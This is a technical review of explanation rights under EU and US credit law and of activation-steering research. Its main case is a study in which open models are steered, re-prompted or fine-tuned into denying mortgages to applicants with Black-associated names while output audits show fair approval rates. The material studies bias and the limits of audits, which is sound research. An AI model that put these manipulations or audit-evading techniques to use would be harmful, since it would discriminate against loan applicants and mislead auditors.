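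Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses the system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (as reproduced in Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so for fully automated credit decisions the GDPR will often apply instead. Article 86 may matter more where a person makes the final decision using the system's output.

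Article 15 does not yet bind lenders' systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for high-risk uses of this kind take effect. The date for Article 86 is less clear, because it concerns the same systems but is in a different chapter, and most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so lenders have little official guidance on how to show that a model is robust enough.

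In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. The sample notices in Regulation B, which implements the Act, include reasons such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Such a reason identifies the factor but not how much more income the applicant would have needed, so a lender can comply without giving a counterfactual. The reason must still be the real one, and the 61% agreement that Freedman and Toni found suggests that simply asking the model is not a reliable way to get it.

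### What a self-generated counterfactual can contribute

An untested answer from the model is poor evidence of the procedure "actually applied". If a lender passes on the answer 645, it tells the applicant something false about its own system. The answer 750 is true but misleads her about how far she was from approval.

A lender can still use the model's answer to start a search. An edit that the model makes freely is usually valid, so it gives the lender a case on the other side of the boundary. If the model refuses the applicant at a score of 640 and approves at 750, the lender can test the midpoint, 695, and keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. Seven runs are enough to locate it at 660.

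Halving the distance to the model's suggestion finds the smallest valid edit if there is a single threshold and only the score changes. When income and debt can change too, it finds a smaller valid edit than the one the model suggested, but another combination of changes may be even smaller. The lender also has to limit the search to things the applicant can change.

Even a tested, minimal counterfactual covers only part of what the law requires. It doesn't list the data the lender used, and it describes the model's decision, which may not be the lender's if a separate rule or an employee can override the model. It also doesn't show that the decision is robust. A model may approve an applicant at exactly 660, matching the explanation, and still refuse her after someone adds an irrelevant sentence to her file.

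## Steering mortgage decisions through the model's internal activations

A model can give the same answer to two versions of an application even though its activations differ between them. Anyone who has the model's weights can measure that difference, enlarge it and add it to the activations while the model runs. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) did this with mortgage applications in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper gives their own views. They conclude that a model can treat Black and White applicants equally and still contain a racial bias strong enough to reverse its decisions.

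### An audit that found no gap

Tripathy and Buckmann began with a name-swap audit, for which they wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans, from lists of 15 each. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model with 48 layers, acted as the underwriter. The software blocked every token except "A" to approve and "B" to deny.

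Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. It approved only the application with the White-associated name in 12 of these and only the one with the Black-associated name in 10. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 83% of the time (p = 0.83). The 95% interval for the gap is about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so any average effect of the names on these applications was small. The average margins did not differ significantly either.

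### From names to a steering vector

Tripathy and Buckmann built their vector by contrastive activation addition, using the pairs of applications. For each pair, they subtracted the last-token activations for the White-associated version from those for the Black-associated version, then averaged the differences across pairs separately for each layer. Because the applications in a pair are identical except for the names, the vector is the average difference the names make to the activations.

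The length of this vector grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the growth as the model amplifying a racial signal, and the fall as a final safeguard against using it. Both may have simpler explanations. A model's activations tend to grow as each layer adds to them, and the vector was about 1% of the activation's size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it hardly grew relative to the activation between those layers. The fall may come from the Hugging Face library they used, which normally returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation. This rescaling would shrink any difference between activations, whether or not it related to race.

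Models also commonly hold information that they don't use in their answers. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) estimated statistics such as county unemployment with a simple regression on the activations of open models. These estimates were better than the models' own written answers. A difference between the activations for two groups of names is therefore not a bias in itself, since it may not affect the decision.

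### Which decisions flipped

Tripathy and Buckmann picked 100 pairs at random and added the vector to the activations one layer at a time, at strengths up to 40. Adding it moves the activations toward the average for Black-associated names, and subtracting it moves them toward the average for White-associated names. At layers 18 to 24, a strength of 40 turned almost all of the 32 approved applications with White-associated names into denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

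They call the result asymmetric because the other combinations produced far fewer flips. By their test, a symmetric effect would flip approvals equally often in both groups when each is pushed toward the other. But a vector that lowers the margin when added should raise it when subtracted, at least while its effect is roughly linear. If both pushes had turned approvals into denials, the likely cause would have been disturbing the activations, regardless of direction. The table compares the reported results with those expected from a vector that simply lowers the margin.

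| Original decision | Names | Pushed toward | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 approvals | White-associated | Black average | Flips | Almost all flipped |
| 31 approvals | Black-associated | White average | No flips | No clear figure |
| 68 denials | White-associated | Black average | No flips | No significant flips |
| 69 denials | Black-associated | White average | Flips, if close enough to the boundary | Few flips |

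The only surprise is that so few denials of applicants with Black-associated names became approvals. Those denials may have been further from the decision boundary than the approvals, since Gemma denied about seven in ten applications and many applicants had very low credit scores. For example, if a typical approval has a margin of 1 and a typical denial a margin of −4, a shift of 2 toward the opposite decision flips the approval but not the denial. Comparing approvals and denials at the same distance from the boundary would show whether any asymmetry remains.

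The paper suggests that few of the 31 approvals with Black-associated names changed to denials when the vector was subtracted, but it gives no rate, and its description confuses approvals with denials. The rate would also be useful as a control for the size of the change to the activations, because the subtracted vector is exactly as long as the added one. If nearly all 31 applications were still approved, a large change alone does not cause denials.

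Qwen2.5-14B also approved both groups at similar rates, but its asymmetry was the reverse of Gemma's, with steering working best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. Qwen may still link race and credit in the same way as Gemma and just be easier to steer in the other direction. This would be the case if the push toward the White average turned denials into approvals. If it turned approvals into denials, Qwen's link is the opposite of Gemma's, which would be hard to explain as a common prejudice absorbed from text.

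Steering did not reliably flip the decisions of a third model, Llama-3.1-8B. At the layers where steering affected it, "A" and "B" together had less than half of the probability, so the model was no longer really answering the question. Blocking all other tokens forces it to output "A" or "B" even then, which looks like a decision. For all three models, "A" always meant approve, so a push toward denial would look the same as a push toward the letter "B".

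### Vectors from later layers and from names within one group

Steering in Gemma's late layers barely worked, even though the vectors were longest there. To test whether those vectors contained information relevant to the decision, Tripathy and Buckmann injected the vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24, a method they call cross-layer steering. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10, and at low strengths it worked better than layer 24's own vector. They conclude that the model keeps strengthening the racial signal but has learned not to use it in the late layers.

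The comparison is flawed because it used the same strengths for vectors of different lengths. The difference peaks at layer 46 and is only beginning to grow at layer 24. If the late vector is four times as long as layer 24's own vector, adding it at a strength of 10 changes the activations by as much as adding layer 24's vector at a strength of 40, and that alone would explain the result. The two vectors may also have much in common, since each layer adds to what it receives from the layer before. A fairer test would make the vectors equally long and remove the part they share.

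The weak effect of late steering can also be explained without learned suppression. Just before the output, adding the vector once changes the average margin by about as much as swapping the names does. The audit found that swapping the names changes the average margin by close to zero, so even adding the vector at 40 times the strength may have little effect. The weak steering near the output is therefore largely the same finding as the audit's equal outcomes.

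The placebo test has the same problem with length. Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names within one group, either both White-associated or both Black-associated. These vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer approvals. They take this as evidence that the effect comes from race and not just from any difference between names. But a placebo vector a fifth as long as the racial one would push only as hard at a strength of 40 as the racial vector does at a strength of 8. And if each name was equally likely to be on either side of a pair, the differences would mostly cancel in the average, however strongly the model reacted to individual names.

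The placebo test shows that Gemma's activations differ more between the two groups of names than within them, but not that the racial direction flips decisions more easily than another direction of the same length would. Scaling the placebo vectors to the length of the racial vector and repeating the test would check this with little extra work.

### Forty times the natural difference

At a strength of 40, a steering vector that is 1% of the activation's size adds a change of about 40% of that size. If the vector is roughly at right angles to the activation, adding it once turns the activation by about half a degree, and adding it 40 times turns it by about 22 degrees. Judging whether that is a lot would require knowing how far the activation moves when something relevant changes, such as a credit score falling from 750 to 600.

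Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a baseline for such experiments. They replace the model's whole activation with the one from another input, which shows how large an effect the model itself produces. In one small model judging a film review, changing the activation along a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole activation. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the answer in the opposite direction, so a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence that the part carries the concept.

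They criticize directions trained to have a large effect, whereas the mortgage vector is a plain average. But raising the vector's strength to 40 also makes its effect larger than any the names produce. When the researchers swapped the names themselves, which includes every effect the names have inside the model, the decision changed in 22 of 1,500 pairs, or 1.5%.

A push that large may also make the model work in a way it never normally would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions, including those based on average differences, often produce activations unlike those from ordinary inputs. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused, because the expected answer then appears for the wrong reason.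 They cite experiments that multiply features by up to 15 as an example of where this is a concern.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had shown how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A search can find a direction that combines two others. Activations for two inputs differ along the first, but that difference doesn't affect the answer. Changes along the second do affect the answer, but the two inputs normally don't differ there. Changing the activation along the combined direction therefore alters the answer, although the model never used that direction to tell the inputs apart. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, which is where the mortgage vector was applied.

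Later evidence is partly reassuring. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked whether successful interventions depended on later neurons being active outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of trained intervention on a grammar task. However, they tested pushes along average differences only up to a strength of 5, which provides little evidence about a strength of 40. Their method could test the mortgage flips directly by steering the model again while holding the later neurons within their normal range and checking whether the denials remain.

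### Race or a general push toward denial

The study did not test a random direction of the same length, so we don't know how many of the 32 approvals one would have flipped. Random directions had varying effects in other studies. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), they caused no clear change in how often a model declined to answer. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered a model's stories toward or away from social events, a random direction shifted the results by 7 to 8 percentage points at high strengths, and the intended directions shifted them by a further 18 to 34 points. Most random directions in *Many Are My Names* (2026) had no consistent effect. It is therefore unlikely that disturbing the activations was enough by itself to flip nearly all 32 approvals, but without a baseline we can't tell how much it contributed.

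A random control would not show that the vector represents race, either. The two lists of names may also differ in how common the names are and in the age, income or region they suggest, and averaging preserves these differences. A vector that mainly represented unfamiliar names could still push the model toward denial. That might be just as unfair to the applicant, but it would be a different bias with a different remedy. One simple check is to ask the steered model to guess the applicant's race.

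Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, made this check on two versions of Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. One feature responded to mentions of Black identity in hospital notes, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they strengthened it, the smaller model described every patient as Black, and the larger model described 78% of them as Black. The share of patients the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger.

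Strengthening a feature for White identity also changed the stated race in 80% and 100% of the outputs, but changed the judgements by only −1 and 9 points. This comparison makes the medical result better evidence of a racial association than the mortgage result, because it shows that steering toward a race doesn't automatically produce a "yes". The effect sizes still don't estimate the bias in ordinary use, since Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced.

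Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, at four layers of Gemma 3, and found no features related to race. They suggest that the model represents race across many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. Google's documentation for these autoencoders, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. But Ahsan and Wallace found their feature with 16,000, in an older Gemma, so size can't be the whole explanation. Ahsan and Wallace took each feature's highest value across the text. If Tripathy and Buckmann looked only at the last token, as in their other measurements, they would have missed a feature that was active only on the name.

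The null result therefore leaves the vector's meaning unconfirmed, so the only evidence that it represents race is still how it was built. The result also doesn't show that the vector fails to represent race, or that race is spread out inside the model.

### Whether fair outputs are enough

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditing a model's outputs is not enough for decisions like these. They suggest that regulators could require suppliers to inject such vectors for race, gender and age and show that decisions do not systematically change.

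One objection is that an applicant cannot inject activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) support this objection mathematically in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model accepts only a limited number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a limited number of points in the continuous space of activations. They prove that adding a steering vector to one of these points almost surely leads to a point that no prompt produces. They conclude that successful steering is evidence of a risk from users only if someone can modify the activations.

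The theorem covers only exact matches and doesn't account for rounding on real hardware. Any activation that gives a negative margin produces a denial, so a text could cause the same denial through a different activation. Tripathy and Buckmann also had a second language model search for instructions that would disadvantage applications with Black-associated names. Under the most effective instructions, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names.

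Rewriting the instructions is a more realistic danger than steering because the lender or its software supplier can do it, although an applicant can't. An audit of outputs can detect the effect if the auditor tests the model with the lender's instructions. The same applies to the fine-tuning experiment, in which training 5,888 weights in a single layer made Gemma consistently deny applicants with Black-associated names. The model was then no longer frozen, and an ordinary comparison of approval rates revealed the change. Both experiments are good reasons to audit the system the lender actually uses, and to repeat the audit whenever its instructions or weights change, but neither is an example of an output audit missing a bias in the system it tested.

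Someone with access to a deployed model's weights could steer it toward denying mortgages, but there are simpler ways to discriminate, such as adding a line of code that rejects applicants based on their names.

An audit tests only the cases in it, which is the stronger argument for looking inside the model. The 1,500 pairs were short forms in which only the name was meant to suggest race. A real file may also contain a letter, an employer or a school, and the model might react to these in ways the audit never tested. A racial vector that changed decisions at low strengths would be a good reason to search for such cases.

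Tripathy and Buckmann's proposed test needs a limit on steering strength, because almost any model will fail if steered strongly enough. The test should also compare the racial vector with other vectors of the same length. If the racial vector still has an unusually large effect at strengths that real applications can produce, the auditor should be able to find an application whose decision changes with the applicant's apparent race, which would be direct evidence of discrimination.

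## Whether steering moves the judgement or the answer letter

In the mortgage study, "A" always means approve, so a push toward denial flips the same decisions as a push toward the letter "B". Swapping the letters separates the two. Suppose a vector turns approvals into denials, and the steered model then gets the same applications with "A" for deny and "B" for approve. If the vector moves the judgement, the model should now answer "A". If it moves the answer letter, the model should still answer "B", which now means approve.

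| Lettering | If the vector follows the meaning | If the vector follows the letter |
|---|---|---|
| A approve, B deny | Approvals become denials | Approvals become denials |
| A deny, B approve | Approvals become denials | Denials become approvals |

In practice, a steering vector can affect both the judgement and the choice of answer letter. Suppose steering moves the margin toward denial by 3 under the original lettering and by −1 after the letters are swapped. If the two effects add, the part that follows the meaning is the average, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the part that follows the letter is half the difference, (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Someone who tested only the original lettering would mistake the whole shift of 3 for a change in judgement.

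The problem dates from contrastive activation addition, which uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at that letter always separated into "A" and "B" groups, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. The usual remedy is to make "A" the target answer in half the questions and "B" in the rest, so that the difference between the letters cancels in the average. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) did this for 40 sets of questions, but the strength of the effect still depended on the letter. Steering worked better with "B" as the target answer on questions about accepting correction, and with "A" on questions about self-awareness.

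### Reassigning the letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, measured how much of a steering effect follows the answer letter rather than the judgement. They used NormBank, a collection of social situations labelled taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to answer "A" for taboo, "B" for normal and "C" for expected.

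For each model, Gao and colleagues built three vectors: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. They computed each vector by applying contrastive activation addition to up to 2,048 pairs of situations that differed in one such detail, using the activations at the last token before the answer. They then froze the vectors, the layer (about three quarters of the way through the model) and the strength, and reassigned the answer letters on new situations.

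They measured two effects. For the vector from taboo to expected, with s for the log-probability of a letter, these are

meaning effect = change in [ s(letter now assigned to "expected") − s(letter now assigned to "taboo") ]

letter effect = change in [ s(C) − s(A) ]

The meaning effect and the letter effect are identical under the original lettering. If the letters are reassigned so that "A" means expected, "B" taboo and "C" normal, the meaning effect compares "A" with "B", while the letter effect still compares "C" with "A". The table gives averages over the four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

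| A, B, C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vector seems to move the answer letter more than the model's view of social norms. A shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target answer over its rival by about 100. In the second row, the vector still multiplies the odds of the old letter by about 20, but it slightly lowers the odds of the intended meaning.

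The vector contained some information about the meaning, despite the −0.33. Each label has each letter equally often across the six letterings, so a constant push on the letters alone would give an average meaning effect of zero. A push on the meaning alone would give 4.63 every time. The six meaning effects average 1.0, so roughly a fifth of the original gain followed the meaning and the rest followed the letter.

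The letter's share is so large partly because "A" stood for taboo in every pair used to build the vectors, so the letters could not cancel out as they do in the method of Tan and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also averaged vectors built under all six letterings and rescaled the result to the original length. Under the original lettering, this balanced vector gained only 1.26, which is close to the 1.0 above and less than the original vector gained. But when the models had to answer with the label itself, such as "expected", the balanced vector gained more than the original, 3.91 compared with 2.85.

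The letter effect exceeded the meaning effect even on the situations that a model labelled correctly under all six letterings. This suggests that the result isn't only due to models losing track of which letter meant what, although without steering they labelled only about half of the situations correctly, compared with a third by guessing.

The vectors might also have pushed toward a position on the page, because "C" was always in the last row. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. In all four models, the effect depended more on the symbol than on the row. A vector built with "C" as its target also pushed toward "Z" and "3", but less strongly. In Mistral, the letter effect was 4.68 with the original letters, 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with digits.

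Qwen was an exception, with an average meaning effect of 2.20 and an average letter effect of 1.55 across all these versions. Llama's averages were 0.08 and 0.56.

### The part of the vector that acts on the letters

Gao and colleagues calculated gradients to find out which part of the vector was responsible. For a given prompt, the gradient g of the difference between two letters' logits points in the direction in which a small change to the activation increases that difference fastest. Adding α·v changes the difference by about α·(g·v), so only the part of v that lies along g matters.

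The gradients from different prompts mostly lay in the same few dimensions, between 4 and 16 depending on the model, out of more than 3,500. With these dimensions as the columns of a matrix U, the vector splits into two perpendicular parts:

v = v₁ + v₂, where v₁ = U·Uᵀ·v

The first part, v₁, made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3% of the letter effect when added alone. The second part made up the other 84.6% and produced 1.0%.

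The 96.3% is not very surprising, because Gao and colleagues chose U to contain at least 90% of the gradients' squared length wherever possible. If the response is roughly linear, nearly any effect on the letters has to come from v₁. The 15.4% is more informative, because a random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in so few dimensions. The steering vector's share was more than 30 times that, even though the vector came from descriptions of social situations.

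Removing v₁ did not isolate a vector for the meaning. In probabilities rather than log-probabilities, the meaning effect after reassignment was only 0.018 with the full vector and fell to 0.006 with v₂ alone.

A vector made only from the average gradient, with the same length as the steering vector, had a letter effect of 0.417, about twice the steering vector's 0.215. It encodes a preference for one letter over another and nothing about social norms. Under the original lettering, it would probably have been mistaken for a very good social-norm vector.

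### Why the letter appears late

The letter effect became larger than the meaning effect in the later layers. With vectors of equal length, the meaning effect was still larger by 0.061 halfway through the models. The letter effect was larger by 0.098 at 62.5% of the depth, 0.236 at 75% and 0.208 at 87.5%. Panickssery and colleagues steered at an earlier layer than any of these, so the NormBank result may not apply to their vectors.

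Models seem to choose an answer before they choose its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) could read the winning option's content from the activations as soon as the model had processed the last option. They could read the letter only closer to the point where the model answers.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in models without steering. Three open models chose among four levels of urgency for a patient. The features identified as medical responded to the patient's description but were all inactive at the last token before the answer. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions made up over 91% of the contributions to the letters' scores. These contributions were calculated, not tested by intervention, and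 steering along the difference between answer formats changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reassigned the answer letters, the models still chose the same recommendation in roughly 64% to 83% of cases, so their choices mostly followed the content. A model can therefore decide by meaning even if its activation just before the answer mostly represents the letters. A vector taken at that point may capture the chosen letter rather than the judgement that led to it.

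Taking the vector from earlier in the prompt nearly removes the letter effect, but it also weakens the meaning effect. When Gao and colleagues used activations from the end of the situation, before the question and options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. It had to fall, because the model had not yet read what the letters stood for. The meaning effect fell from 0.017 to 0.007. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the last token of the prompt gives the strongest steering signals, so researchers who choose the position with the largest effect are likely to choose the one where the letter has the most influence.

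### Where steering followed the meaning

The result varied between tasks. On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of actions to be judged bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect exceeded the letter effect under all five letter reassignments, though the letter effect was larger in up to two of the four models, depending on the reassignment.

The choice of layer, rather than the task, could explain much of the difference between the Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank results. Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma about halfway through the layers on Social Chemistry 101, but three quarters of the way through in their main NormBank experiment. At half depth, the NormBank vectors also moved the judgement more than the answer letter. Running both tasks at the same depths would settle the question.

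On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger on average under all five reassignments. It exceeded the meaning effect by 3.09 in Gemma, 2.65 in Mistral and 1.27 in Llama. In Qwen, the meaning effect was larger by 1.97, and it was larger under every reassignment. Qwen was among the most accurate models on this task, but accuracy does not seem to explain the difference, because Gemma was also fairly accurate, at 64% to 67%, and followed the letter most strongly.

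The finding also holds with another steering method. Gao and colleagues repeated the NormBank test, replacing contrastive activation addition with a method that changes the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In the three models where this method worked under the original lettering, the letter effect was again larger under every reassignment.

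### From the right label to a changed judgement

A vector that follows the meaning may still only favour a word. Gao and colleagues built a vector from short prompts that named a label, such as "expected", without describing a situation. When the models answered in words, this vector gained 2.62, nearly as much as the 2.85 gained by the vector built from real situations. The vector built from real situations also made the models slightly worse at telling which of two situations was more acceptable, lowering their accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the answer format.

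Multiple-choice results can also differ from what a model writes. Gao and colleagues applied steering vectors from Panickssery and colleagues to two Llama 2 models, and three language models rated the written answers from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in rating of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.1 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.1 |

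The refusal vector made the models favour the option that refuses, but it didn't make them refuse more often in writing. Swapping the letters "A" and "B" barely changed the vector's effect on the options, so a preference for one letter doesn't explain the result. The opposite happened with sycophancy, where the vector worked in writing but a researcher who tested only the options would have discarded it. The two kinds of test used different steering strengths, which may explain some of the disagreement.

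A third possibility is that a vector strengthens whichever answer the model already rates as more likely. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, subtracted activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones and added the resulting vector to Gemma-3-4B. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more likely, correct or not. Reassigning the letters might not reveal this, since the same answer can remain the more likely one. However, adding a vector that only strengthens the more likely answer can't explain a change of decision, because it widens that answer's lead.

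Some interventions change what a model calculates next. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models to write down the state after each move in a series. They then altered the internal representation of one written state and left the text unchanged. The models applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model toward one answer.

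Ordinary steering vectors did not work this way in the other tests, on translation and verb tense. The vectors that succeeded were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt. When scaled down to that length, they had little effect.

### Pain, pleasure and the digits 2 and 3

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) directly compared steering along a concept with steering along the answer tokens. Gemma-2-9B played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others added that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The margin is the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", and it averaged 1.25 without steering.

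The concept axis was the average activation for the pleasure prompts minus the average for the pain prompts. The answer-token axis was the difference between the output matrix's vectors for "2" and "3". Bianco and Shiller scaled both to length 1 and added them at layer 15 of 42, at strengths up to 200 in either direction.

| Axis | Change in margin at +200 | Change in margin at −200 |
|---|---|---|
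| Concept (pleasure minus pain) | +0.94 | −1.56 |
| Answer tokens ("2" minus "3") | +49.8 | −59.2 |

Bianco and Shiller included the token axis to check their code, not as a fair comparison with the concept vector, because adding it just before the output raises "2" over "3" by construction. The comparison still shows that if only about 2% to 3% of the concept vector's length lay along the token axis, that alone would account for the vector's whole effect.

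An overlap of that size can arise by chance. In a space of about 3,600 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1.7% of its length along any given axis, enough here to move the margin by 0.8 to 1.0. The study did not test random vectors, so the concept's effect may be no larger than a random vector's. At layer 13, the same procedure moved the margin in the opposite direction, which is also evidence against a stable effect.

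The prompts also always paired pleasure with 2 and pain with 3. At −200 the average margin fell to −0.31, so the average preference changed from 2 to 3. A push toward pain should have made the painful option less attractive, but the average also includes prompts about pleasure, where less pleasure is a reason to give up 2. Bianco and Shiller suggest reordering the digits or replacing them with neutral symbols in future experiments.

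### A test for a claimed flip

Gao and colleagues, like Bianco and Shiller, report average shifts in the margin, not flip rates. To show that steering flips a judgement, an experimenter should start with the cases that the unsteered model decides the same way under every lettering. The experimenter then changes the letters while keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed, and counts flips to the intended decision separately for each lettering.

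Suppose 50 loan approvals are eligible. If steering turns 45 into denials under the original lettering and 43 after the letters are swapped, the vector moves the judgement. If the counts are 45 and 2, it moves the answer letter, and reporting only the average flip rate of 47% would hide the difference between the two letterings. Random vectors of the same length should flip far fewer decisions under both letterings. A swap is still needed when the answers are words instead of letters, because a model can also favour a word such as "No".

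The steered model should also deny the loan when it writes its decision without a list of options. A stricter check is to ask what the bank should do next, without first asking the model for a decision. If the model picks "deny" from a list but writes that the bank should pay out the money, steering has changed which option it picks but not its judgement.

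## Which inputs flip under steering and which do not

The same vector, added at the same strength, can flip one decision and leave a similar one unchanged. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried to flip more decisions by choosing which layers to steer for each input. They used Anthropic's Persona collection, in which a model answers yes or no to statements about its own character, such as "It is important to be organized and tidy" or "I am flighty and irresponsible". The trait answer is the one that fits the trait, whether or not it is true of the model. For conscientiousness, the trait answer is yes to the first statement and no to the second.

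Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B were steered toward the trait answer on six traits. Each trait had one vector per layer, built from 700 questions by contrastive activation addition, and 100 other questions for testing. Up to five layers were steered, at strength 1 in each layer or at 1/√K when steering K layers. The trait answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, so a vector that only favoured the word "yes" would push the model toward the trait answer on one half and away from it on the other.

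### Three ways to choose the layers

Both models have 32 layers, which gives 32·31·30/6 = 4,960 possible sets of three layers. Exhaustive search tries every set on each question and keeps the one that raises the probability of the trait answer most. This shows the best possible result, but it isn't usable in practice because it takes 4,960 runs per question and requires knowing the trait answer.

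The greedy rule steers one layer at a time and records how much each layer l raises the probability of the trait answer on question x. Calling this gain m_l(x), the rule picks the K layers with the largest gains:

S(x) = the set of K layers with the largest Σ m_l(x)

This takes 32 runs instead of 4,960, but it also requires the trait answer. It can go wrong when two layers work well alone but add little to each other. Averaged over all test questions, it lost at most about 2.6 percentage points compared with exhaustive search. The vectors from layers 13 to 19 point in similar directions, so one of these layers can often replace another. Many of the best triples were effectively pairs. On questions with room for improvement, a third of Llama's best triples and 61% of Aya's included a bottom layer that had almost no effect.

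The third method is a small network that ranks the layers using only the text of the question. Nelwan and Wicaksono trained it on the single-layer gains for 200 questions. It therefore needs trait answers only during training.

The table shows the average percentage-point rise in the probability of the trait answer from steering three layers at strength 1. It leaves out questions where that probability was at least 0.99 before steering.

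| How the layers are chosen | Needs the trait answer in use | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Yes | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Greedy rule | Yes | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Trained network | No | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two fixed triples, one per guessed answer | No | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| One fixed triple | No | 25.4 | 15.9 |

Averaged over the six traits, the network recovered 93% of the best possible gain on Llama and 66% on Aya. The Aya figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 51% to 78%. Aya already gave the trait answer with near certainty on 80% of the questions, which left only 8 to 32 questions per trait.

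### Guessing which answer to push toward

The method in the fourth row of the table uses a simple classifier to guess from the question whether the trait answer is yes or no. It then steers one fixed set of three layers for yes and another for no. This did about as well as the network on Llama and better on Aya, so most of the gain came from identifying which answer to push toward.

The choice of layers can determine which way steering moves an answer, because the same trait's vectors can have opposite effects at different layers. On one question about consciousness, where "no" was the answer that matched the trait, steering Aya at layers 14, 15 and 16 raised the probability of "no" from 25% to 88%, while steering at layers 18, 19 and 24 lowered it to 4%.

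Ranking the layers for each question still had some value on Llama. Finding the two fixed triples took 155 times as many runs as collecting the network's training data. When Nelwan and Wicaksono limited the search for triples to the number of runs used to collect the network's data, the triples still beat the network in all 12 comparisons on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama.

They also gave each question the best layers of another question with the same trait answer, which lowered the gain by 2 to 10 points. They take this as evidence that the best layers depend on the individual question, but the gain could hardly have risen, because exhaustive search had already found the best triple for each question. The network's lead over two fixed triples, which was narrow or absent, is better evidence of how much choosing layers for each question helps in practice.

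The classifier's guess was right in 96.6% of the test runs, so a developer who only wants the trait answer could return the guess and skip the language model. Steering is useful only if it also changes what the model writes next, and it did so in some cases. A judge model rated the answer and explanation together as endorsing the trait in 64% of Llama's steered responses, compared with 48% without steering. For Aya, the share rose from 34% to 45%.

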